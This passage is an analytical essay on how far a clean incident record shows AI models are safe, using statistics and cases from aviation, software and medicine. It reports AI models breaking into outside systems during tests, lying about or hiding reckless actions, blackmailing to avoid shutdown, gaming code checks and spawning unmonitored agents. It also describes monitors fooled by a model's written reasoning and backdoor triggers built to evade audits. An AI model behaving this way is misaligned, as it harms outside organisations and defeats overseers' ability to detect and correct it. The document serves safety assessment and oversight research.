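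METR also complained that Anthropic never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would contradict its conclusion. A developer that sets no threshold in advance can class each new problem as minor, as NASA did with the eroded O-rings, though Anthropic may well have classified these cases correctly. Anthropic later found incidents in its old logs that it had missed, and in August 2026 it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

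### How similar must two models be?

Opus 4.6 had been in public use for about two months when Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos Preview. AI models change much faster than aircraft or reactor software, and each new one differs substantially from the last. Anthropic acknowledges that even a little extra training can change a model's behaviour significantly, so it expects to repeat its audit for nearly every new model. The exception is small patches that use less than 5% of the computing power used in the previous model's final training.

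The Opus 4.6 report lists changes that would cast doubt on applying its conclusions to a later model. One is five times as many episodes of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Another is an improvement equivalent to a fivefold increase in computing power. It helps that Anthropic set these limits beforehand, but they measure how much training changed, and a small change could still affect a model's goals.

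METR had access to unpublished details of how Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It concluded that the changes between them were "plausibly significant enough" that Opus 4.5's behaviour could not give strong assurance about Opus 4.6. METR classed this as a minor issue and still agreed that Anthropic's current methods were relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, consistent goals. Anthropic described the next step, to Mythos Preview, as larger.

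Doubt about whether the new model is similar enough to the earlier ones limits how much the old record can contribute, as with the self-driving car that moved from winter to summer. If an assessor is only 90% confident that it is similar enough, the old record alone cannot guarantee more than 90% confidence in the new model, however many people used the earlier ones.

The argument also treats several models as successes of one development method. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, even ten successes in ten would leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next model has a harmful goal, so an assessor needs further evidence to call the risk "very low".

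People also give more capable models different work. Anthropic compares Mythos Preview to an experienced mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Staff gave the model more access than its predecessors and supervised it less often. So some of the earlier models' clean record comes from situations where they had less opportunity to do harm.

### What real use adds to testing

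The best argument for relying on deployment is that no test comes close to its scale. More than a billion people now use AI models. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day.

By the rule of three, a thousand test queries without a failure put an upper limit of 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate. A billion queries in real use without a reported failure would put the limit at 3 in 100,000, a hundred times lower, even if people noticed and reported only one failure in 10,000. Deployment can therefore give much stronger evidence than testing about ordinary, visible faults, which different users can notice independently.

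Real use also helps detect models that behave well only because they recognise a test. METR thinks that models can often tell when a scenario is artificial, and that good behaviour in such scenarios is then not very informative. Anthropic addresses this mainly by studying how its own staff use the model for real work. If a model behaved well only because it recognised tests, its behaviour should change at least sometimes in real work. Anthropic saw no major change of this kind in earlier models. Users found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to write code that passed the automatic checks without solving the task, but this problem had already shown up before release. Such agreement between tests and use is evidence that the tests were working.

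Use of Mythos Preview revealed behaviour that the tests had not. Anthropic says the most concerning behaviour in the early trial appeared when staff used the model in complex settings. In fewer than one in 500,000 responses, the model was dishonest about its reckless actions or tried to make them harder to notice. A test with 10,000 responses would have had at most about a 2% chance of including one such case.

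METR also relied partly on public use when it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations." This evidence comes from Opus 4.6's own record, so it does not depend on a comparison with Opus 4.5.

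Those weeks are better evidence about the model's abilities than about its goals. Users like to show off what a new model can do, so a dramatic hidden ability would probably have come to light quickly. METR needed such evidence because it considered Anthropic's case that the model's abilities were limited thin. That case relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had initially said that it probably could or already did, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. A harmful goal would be much less likely to surface in a few weeks, because a model waiting to act on it would give users nothing unusual to show off.

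### Faults that users notice and faults that they miss

A visible fault can come to light quickly. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, that made it flatter users and agree with them far too readily. Within days, people were posting examples online, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The results of OpenAI's tests before release and of a small user trial had looked good, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off.

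This fault was easy to detect because it appeared in ordinary conversations, users could see it on the screen, and many of them remembered how the model had behaved the week before. Suppose one conversation in ten contained obvious flattery, and one user in 10,000 who saw it complained publicly. Ten million conversations would then produce about a hundred complaints. If OpenAI had instead made the model slightly more flattering every month for a year, fewer people might have noticed.

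A related fault in Claude Opus 4 was much harder to see. Before release, Anthropic briefly tested how the model responded to people who seemed to have serious delusions. The results were promising, because the model gently disputed the delusion early in the conversation. After release, a larger investigation with simulated users showed that the model became less reliable if the user kept insisting, and often ended up encouraging the delusion. Few real conversations go that way, and when one does, the person who would have to report the problem believes the model is right. Anthropic learned how serious the fault was through further research, and added measures to reduce it.

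Slightly bad advice may cause harm that nobody notices. Suppose 10,000 people ask a model how to handle a business decision that normally goes wrong 10% of the time, and the model's advice raises this to 11%. About 1,100 of them will have a bad result instead of 1,000. None of the 1,100 can tell whether the advice caused their bad result, and most would have had the same result without it. However many users the model has, the extra harm can be detected only by comparing them with people who received different advice.

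Anthropic faces the same difficulty when it uses its models for safety research. A model could slow the work by writing slightly worse code or suggesting unpromising experiments, and each instance would look like an ordinary mistake. Anthropic considers its monitoring only a weak protection against this. It thinks the risk is low mainly because it has found no sign of a goal that would motivate such behaviour, and because staff do not rely blindly on the model's work.

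### Triggers that ordinary use never supplies

Some faults appear only in conditions that users have not yet created. Anthropic deliberately trained a model to have such a fault. The model put bugs into code only after it had worked through several separate sessions using the same file of notes. Anthropic then audited the model with the methods it uses before a release and did not find the fault.

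Anthropic's staff were not using models in this way at the time. A model with the same fault could therefore have worked for them for months without incident, then started to insert bugs when somebody introduced a new tool that kept such a file. Anthropic similarly concludes that most of the remaining risk from faults its assessment did not reveal comes from changes in how its staff use the model. However, audits had found the planted faults in all three earlier exercises of this kind, and Anthropic's monitoring detected the bugs once the model began to insert them.

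An attacker can plant a trigger that is even less likely to occur by accident. They might slip examples into a model's training data so that it misbehaves when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and they would choose a phrase that nobody else would type. Trouble-free use by a billion people who never type the phrase is no better evidence against the fault than trouble-free use by one. Anthropic expects narrowly targeted faults like this to be especially difficult to catch.

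Researchers can test a model under rare conditions by creating them. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe four kinds of failure in leading models acting as autonomous agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Their earlier experiments included scenarios where models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Ordinary use might continue for a long time without producing such a situation. But an artificial scenario can also exaggerate a danger if the model treats it as a game. METR took this into account when considering Opus 4.6's deceptive behaviour in a simulated business, because the model had occasionally indicated that it thought it was in a simulation.

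### Estimating failures too rare for testing

A test normally records only whether the model failed. Jones and colleagues get more information from each query by measuring how close the model came to failing. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a safe answer many times and then a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. Developers can estimate it by repeating the query or, for a specific harmful answer, by calculating that answer's probability directly from the model.

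Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches, which is roughly what to expect from the worst of *n* queries. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to follow the pattern

−log *Q*(*n*) ≈ *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* are positive constants that depend on the model and the type of query. They estimate the constants from the ten highest probabilities in the test, then use the formula to predict the worst query in a much larger set.

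For example, suppose the worst query in a hundred has a one-in-a-million (10^−6) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in a thousand has a one-in-10,000 (10^−4) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If the pattern continues, it shrinks by a third of its current value each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Number of queries | Exponent for the worst query | Chance that the worst query produces a harmful answer |
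|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who tried a thousand queries once each would almost certainly see no harmful answer. But 100,000 queries of the same kind would probably include one that produced a harmful answer about once in every 60 attempts, and anyone who found that query could repeat it until it did.

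Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They used an AI model to write 100,000 queries for each substance, then checked how well small samples could forecast the worst query in much larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The rule of three is much less informative with the same sample, because even if none of the 900 queries produced a harmful answer, it would still allow for about 300 in 90,000.

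Across all the sample sizes tested for these requests, the new method's forecasts were off by an average factor of about 50, measured on a logarithmic scale, compared with about 250 for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they give developers false confidence. The new method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

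The method also needs somebody to specify the harmful behaviour in advance, and it assumes that the test queries come from the same mix as later ones. It would probably have missed the fault that depended on a memory file. If no test query involves such a file, the model may never come close to inserting a bug, in which case there is no trend to extend. The misuse tests left out attackers who adapt their queries after seeing what works.

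Jones and colleagues note that developers can draw the method's test queries from a trial release, so that the sample resembles what real users ask. A developer could then estimate how close the model had come to failing in conversations that all ended well, which a count of incidents would not show. But the forecast could be wrong if people later used the model differently than they did during the trial.

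## What did an AI developer find when it searched its old records?

The continuity argument depends on somebody noticing when a model does harm. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed the results of searching its own logs for unreported trouble. Its search of past security tests revealed break-ins at outside organizations. It also reviewed eleven months of contractors' conversations on which safety filters had not run, and found no clear misuse.

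### Break-ins during security tests

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own tests, in which a model must break into a practice system and find hidden text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Within a day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in each of which a model had gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's real systems.

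The incidents happened during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic also ran the models without the filters that block hacking in its released products, to measure what the models could do. The incidents are therefore poor evidence about how released models behave with ordinary customers, though they do show how reliable the tests' record of "no known incidents" had been as evidence of safety.

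The clean record had meant little, because hardly anyone was in a position to notice an incident. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the affected organizations, and neither had detected the activity. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the tests knew that the connection was open. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company watched some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it only ran automated reviews afterwards, on a sample of the transcripts (the logs of what a model wrote and did). The three incidents involved six runs, so if the sample had been one run in a hundred, chosen at random, it would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them.

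The first search was also incomplete. Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and relied on an AI agent to search its transcripts, but the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The runs contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

When Anthropic argued in February and April that people would have seen warning signs in its earlier models, the January incident had already happened, but nobody knew about it. The argument concerns models with hidden harmful goals, so the incident does not refute it. In a longer assessment published in September, Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that a model had goals beyond its assigned task or had tried to evade oversight. That makes the delay more worrying, because the January incident went unnoticed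 for about seven months even though the model made no attempt to conceal what it did. In Anthropic's defence, far more people watch what models do in ordinary use than in a test that runs unattended for many hours.

### How much the wider scan rules out

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from security tests, many other evaluations, training and other sources. It first searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

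The first search had failed because it left out relevant transcripts. Scanning almost everything largely solves that problem, but a scan of any size can still fail to recognize an incident in a transcript that it covers. Suppose there is some other kind of incident, and the scan found none. The rule of three, adjusted for detection, then gives these limits:

| Chance that the scan recognizes such an incident | Upper bound on the rate, with 95% confidence | Incidents in 481 million transcripts at that rate |
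|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 80 million | 6 |
| 10% | 1 in 16 million | 30 |
| 1% | 1 in 1.6 million | 300 |
| 0 | None | Any number |

The scan found all four known incidents, but this is weak evidence about which row applies. Even if the four were a random sample of all incidents, finding them all would show with 95% confidence only that the scan detects at least about 47% of incidents. They were not random, since Anthropic already knew about them when it set up the scan. If a model did damage entirely inside Anthropic's own network, the transcript might contain no web address for the first stage to find, and the second stage would never review it.

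AI reviewers can also be misled by what a model writes. Anthropic tested whether a different monitor, which reviews its staff's use of models after the fact, would have caught the first three incidents. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor treated this as true and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, but it flagged about half when researchers removed the model's written reasoning. The monitor would have caught an unreleased research model too, but probably only because that model eventually noticed the harm it had done and wrote about it.

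The large scan detected the Mythos 5 run, so it doesn't have quite the same weakness. But if persuasive reasoning can hide one incident from an AI reviewer, it can hide others like it, and scanning more transcripts would not help. Other companies' monitors have weaknesses too. METR describes a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, found several new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to watch for misbehaving models.

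The size of the scan can also make the danger look smaller than it is. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in every 69 million transcripts scanned. But the scan's first stage found signs of internet access in fewer than 2% of those transcripts, and a model with no connection cannot break into an outside system. In the first search, which covered only tests where a connection seemed possible, the rate was six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500.

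The rate can be far higher under the right conditions. Anthropic built a simulated test that the model could complete only by doing something it wasn't allowed to do. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. These figures are probably too high for real use, because the system running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behavior and some models correctly thought they were in a simulation. Even so, the rate clearly depends on the conditions, as it did for the old flaw in FFmpeg.

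### What the transcripts proved

Anthropic at first misjudged some of the incidents it had found. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written.

One experiment helped change Anthropic's view. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during its run, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognized such evidence after only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that let it carry on with its task.

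Anthropic had also been encouraged in July by the unreleased research model, its newest, which stopped its attack when it detected that the target was real. Researchers later reran the model many times from the point where it had stopped, and it stopped again in only about one rerun in twenty. The original outcome had probably been lucky, and judging the model by that single transcript would have been the same mistake as taking comfort from a near miss.

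A transcript may also be fake. METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. A search of such logs could miss an incident even if the search itself made no errors.

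The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI developers. METR also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. That could reveal much more than the usual outside review. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Reviewers with only that kind of access can find weak arguments, but they have little chance of finding an incident the company missed.

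### Eleven months without filters

The second case concerns filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In those eleven months, about 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges with the models. Anthropic disclosed the problem in its August 2026 risk report.

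A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. If a contractor had asked for help with a weapon, no one would have received an alert, so the absence of alerts was no evidence of safety. There was also a real opportunity for misuse. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic says that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

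Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could reconstruct much of the missing record. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message a person had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
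| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations covered information that could be used for either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased the risk to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The red-teaming transcripts make this result more convincing. They contained the kind of request the review was looking for, so they show that Sonnet 5 could recognize at least some such requests. Anthropic could estimate the detection probability directly by counting how many red-teaming conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

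But red-teaming would also have given a malicious contractor the best cover, and Anthropic acknowledges that a red-teaming job would have been enough to get access. Staff read only 30 of those 378 transcripts. By the rule of three, finding no problems in 30 transcripts is still consistent with real misuse in up to about one in ten of the 378. Reading the other 348 would have taken little work compared with checking 133 million exchanges.

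### One record overturned, one largely confirmed

Before the searches, Anthropic knew of no incidents in either area and had hardly any means of noticing one. Nobody could have told from the two clean records in which area break-ins had happened. Someone who trusted both records would have been wrong about the tests and, as far as anyone can tell, right about the contractors, but would have had no better reason to trust one than the other.

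Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a set of old transcripts contains a serious incident. If nobody searches them, another year without reports leaves that chance at 20%, but a search with a 90% chance of detecting such an incident lowers it to about 2% if it finds nothing. If the search does find an incident, the assessor knows the transcripts contain one, and engineers have a problem to fix. Both of Anthropic's searches therefore made its records more informative, though one result was bad news and the other was mostly good.

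### Why the risk ratings went up

Although Anthropic found no clear misuse by contractors, it concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A calculation shows why that is reasonable. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a company's internal checks are good. Suppose also that a gap like this has a 5% chance of lasting eleven months if the checks are good and a 50% chance if they are poor. Learning that the gap lasted that long would lower the assessor's confidence to about 29%, whether or not anyone exploited it.

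Anthropic changed two ratings in August, and the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* treats them separately. One change was retrospective. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon "very low" without considering the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The company now says the risk at that time was "low".

The other change, also from "very low" to "low", was to the rating of the current risk that a model's own misaligned behavior leads to catastrophe. Anthropic attributed this change to the recent incidents in security tests. It still thought its arguments probably supported "very low", but said it had raised the rating because it was less certain. According to Mythos 5's review of the draft, which Anthropic had requested, senior staff had argued on both sides.

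In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi doubts that "very low" was ever justified. Anthropic relies partly on the claim that its automated monitoring would reveal widespread misbehavior by a model, but thezvi points out that the company didn't notice the break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The objection is strong against any claim that Anthropic would notice rare misbehavior, but weaker against the claim about widespread misbehavior, because a model that acted badly in many conversations would be much easier to catch than one that did so in a few test runs.

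Other failures in the August report make further undiscovered gaps more plausible. thezvi describes how filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of the training data were set up wrongly for several generations of models without anyone noticing. In another case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers with access to very sensitive resources, and the agent started other agents that nobody was monitoring. The company found out only because an agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident.

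The public record is still missing at least one incident that Anthropic knows about. The company removed it entirely from the published report. Mythos 5's review called it one of the most informative incidents about how well aligned the models are, and argued that Anthropic could have described it in general terms instead.

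## How can a clean record be made into stronger evidence?

Before its log searches in 2026, Anthropic didn't know how likely it was to notice a break-in, so its clean record was very weak evidence of safety. People can often measure, or at least estimate, the chance of noticing an incident without waiting for a disaster.

### Fault seeding

Someone can test how well reviewers find faults by planting a few and counting how many the reviewers find. *Software Quality* traces the method to Harlan Mills, who described it in an IBM technical report.

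1. Plant a known number of faults in a copy of the program.
2. Have reviewers search the copy without telling them where the planted faults are.
3. Work out what share of the planted faults they found.
4. Assume that they found the same share of the real faults, and divide the number of real faults they found by that share.

If the reviewers find 8 of 10 planted faults and 40 real ones, the program probably had about 50 real faults, of which 10 remain. But ten planted faults are a small sample. Reviewers who normally find between 44% and 97% of such faults could plausibly find 8 of 10, so the real total could be between 41 and 90. An exercise in Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* uses 100 planted faults. Testers find 73 of them and 219 real ones, which suggests 300 real faults in total, with 81 still to find. With this larger sample, the plausible range for the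 total is only about 270 to 350.

Seeding is especially useful when reviewers find no real faults, because it helps show how likely they were to find one if it existed. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that an infusion pump's software has one serious fault. If reviewers find no real faults but find 8 of 10 planted ones, that chance falls to about 17%. If they find only 1 of the 10, it falls to about 47%.

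The estimate of remaining faults is too low if planted faults are easier to find than real ones. If the reviewers found 80% of the planted faults but only 40% of the real ones, the 40 real faults they found would be out of a total of 100, leaving 60 instead of 10. This is a serious worry for old software, because people plant the kinds of fault they can think of, and few people would have thought to plant anything like the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw.

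One remedy is to give reviewers a program with a real fault that went unnoticed for years, as it was before the repair, and see whether they find the fault. Such faults are harder to find than invented ones, but the test still covers only faults that some method could find. An AI reviewer's training data may also include descriptions of them.

Seeding also carries a practical danger. The university's page quotes a guide to software engineering: "Inserting faults into software involves the obvious risk of leaving them there". Working on a copy reduces that risk.

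The same method can test an audit of an AI model. Anthropic's auditors found the planted fault in three exercises and missed it in a fourth. That result is consistent with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. To show with 95% confidence that an audit catches at least 95% of such faults, auditors would have to find 59 out of 59.

### Capture and recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the ones they catch, releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a later catch. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, researchers first applied this method to software inspection in 1992. The method needs only two teams that search independently, and no one has to plant faults.

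Suppose one team finds 20 faults and another finds 15, with 5 in common. The second team found a quarter of the first team's faults. If it found a quarter of all the faults, its 15 must be a quarter of 60. The general formula is

total ≈ (first team's faults × second team's faults) / faults in common

The teams have found 30 different faults between them, so about 30 remain. The estimated total is sensitive to the overlap. It would be 75 with four faults in common and 50 with six. If neither team finds anything, the formula gives no answer, so seeding is needed when the result is completely clean.

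Teams that share a method underestimate the number of faults. Suppose the program has 120 faults, but both teams use the same kind of fuzzer, which can find only 60 of them. The first team finds a third of those 60 and the second finds a quarter, so we again expect them to find 20 and 15 faults, with 5 in common. The estimate is still 60, but 90 faults remain unfound instead of 30.

The same error occurs when both teams could find any fault but some faults are much easier to find than others. Suppose 20 of 60 faults are easy. The first team finds 15 easy faults and 5 hard ones, while the second finds 12 easy and 3 hard. They will have about nine easy faults in common and probably no hard ones, which gives an estimate of 33 faults in total. The teams would believe about seven faults remained when there were 34.

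Studies of real inspections show this problem. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the underestimates were substantial. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report underestimates, and improved their results with a correction based on experience. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* tried a similar correction, adjusting estimates using the errors from other inspections, but found limits to it both in theory and in the data. It recommends a model that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

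The estimate can also be too high, for example if two teams divide the code between them and so find few of the same faults. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* examined requirements documents from a university project course, with defects that the writers had made by accident. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, though they still helped people decide whether to inspect again.

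A 2017 RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart shows how little separate searches can overlap. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* describes their data as 207 exploits (working attacks on vulnerabilities) that one private research group developed between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart looked at how many of the vulnerabilities later became public. CyberScoop quotes the report as saying that after a year, others had found about 5.7% of a given stockpile. Over the full 14 years, the overlap was 40%, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.

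If outsiders find 5.7% of one group's vulnerabilities in a year, recapture logic implies that they find only about one in 18 of all such vulnerabilities. This estimate is rough because the group may have preferred flaws that others were unlikely to find, and nobody could count discoveries that other parties kept secret. Another 2017 study, from Harvard's Belfer Center, found much more overlap, with 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities found independently at least twice within a year. Even at that rate, a year of searching would reveal no more than about a fifth of the flaws.

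Both studies predate the AI-assisted searches of 2026. If everyone now searches with similar models, the overlap between their findings will probably rise. A high overlap implies, under the formula, that few flaws remain, but it would be just as high if the models all missed the same flaws.

### Random deep audits

In an audit, reviewers thoroughly examine a small random sample of past uses and check how many of the failures they find were already in the record. Medicine has unusually good data of this kind, because a patient's chart often contains signs of harm that nobody reported.

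The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services examined the care of 770 patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people, who were discharged from hospital in October 2018. Reviewers found 299 harm events, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). The inspector general asked the hospitals about 266 of these. Hospitals had failed to capture 49% of them in any reporting or surveillance system, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%. At those rates, a hospital with 100 harm events on record may have had about 200 to 290.

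HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that staff often did not consider the unrecorded events to be harm, or said that recording them was not standard practice. Many hospitals also defined harm narrowly. In these cases, staff may have noticed what happened to the patient without recording it.

An earlier audit, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimated that reporting systems captured only 14% of harm events. Hospitals may have improved since then, but the later audit also included other surveillance systems, which may explain part of the difference.

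Regulators heard of even fewer events. In HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, hospitals were required to report 15 of the captured events to outside authorities but reported only five. If hospitals capture about half of reportable events and then report a third of those, roughly one in six reaches the authorities. The sample is small, but a regulator who had received no reports would have little reason to feel reassured.

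Even when a record is completely clean, an audit can also show how poor detection is. Suppose an office has made 200,000 payments with its payroll program and received no complaints. Auditors recalculate 1,000 payments chosen at random and find three wrong. That suggests about 600 wrong payments in all, although the number could plausibly be anywhere from 120 to 1,750. If 600 were wrong and none drew a complaint, the rule of three implies that people report fewer than one in 200 wrong payments.

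An audit's main weakness is that a small sample will probably miss rare failures. If a kind of harm affects one patient in 10,000, a sample of 770 has only about a 7% chance of including a case. Auditors can use the reporting rate for common failures to estimate the reporting rate for rare ones, but the estimate may be wrong if people are more likely to report a death than a bruise. An audit also misses anything that left no trace in the files.

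### What near-miss reports add

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the air traffic controller's clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

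The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report within ten days. This gives people a reason to report mistakes that nobody else would have discovered.

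A clean record is stronger evidence if it also covers near misses, because they are more common than accidents. Suppose a fault causes 50 near misses for every accident, and people report every accident but only one near miss in ten. A faulty fleet that averages 0.5 accidents over some period would then also average 2.5 near-miss reports. If we start with a 0.5 probability that the fleet has the fault, a period without accidents lowers it to 0.38. If there are no near-miss reports either, it falls to about 0.05.

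Voluntary reporting can strengthen a clean record only for faults that give warnings before they cause an accident, and only if people keep reporting. Because the reports are voluntary, their number is a poor measure of how often these warnings occur. Reports may increase because the danger has grown or only because people are more willing to report.

### What AI developers must report

AI incident laws are newer, and several have not taken effect. The table shows their status as of 5 December 2026. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so the American duties come from state laws.

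| Law | Deadline for reports | In force? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm | Yes, since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Formally since August 2026, but probably with little effect yet |
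| California's SB 53 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Not compared here | From 2027 |

The EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices, has hardly anything to cover until the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk apply. Those rules are in Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the 2026 amendments postponed these sections to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The reporting duty's own start date did not move because it is in a different chapter.

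These laws mainly require reports of serious harm, so they would leave out many near misses. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, a California official told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law covers a limited set of incidents, such as deaths, injuries, and dangerous deception by a model outside a test. The state's emergency office, which receives the reports, replied that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. This narrow scope is reasonable for a mandatory system with fines, but it leaves out incidents of the kind that aviation collects through voluntary reports.

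The EU's rules go somewhat further. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI also filed an EU report after its agents hijacked a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that there is no obvious deadline for reporting unintended model behavior that causes no concrete harm, and that the reporting duties begin only once a model is on the market. OpenAI said it never released the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

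California's emergency office must publish its first anonymized summary of incidents on 1 January 2027. If it lists few or none, that will be weak evidence of safety. The break-ins that companies disclosed in 2026 did not meet the threshold for reporting, and a state legislator said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so a company that never searches its logs may have nothing to report. Individual reports are exempt from public records requests, as they will be in New York, so a customer who has heard of no incidents can't conclude that the state has received no reports.

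Public databases don't fill this gap, because they depend on what reaches the news. The OECD incident monitor's entry on Anthropic's break-ins, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, covers three organizations and the months from April to July, but leaves out the January incident that Anthropic's first search missed.

In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations to expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The recommendations are not yet law. Independent testing would help most with incidents that a developer has not discovered, since a wider duty to report would still depend on somebody finding them.

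### Questions to ask about a clean record

Anyone who is asked to rely on a clean record can put five questions to the people who offer it.

1. What did they look for? "No incidents" may mean no deaths, no successful attacks, or no events that met a legal definition. A hospital with a narrow definition of harm can have a clean record while its patients are being hurt.
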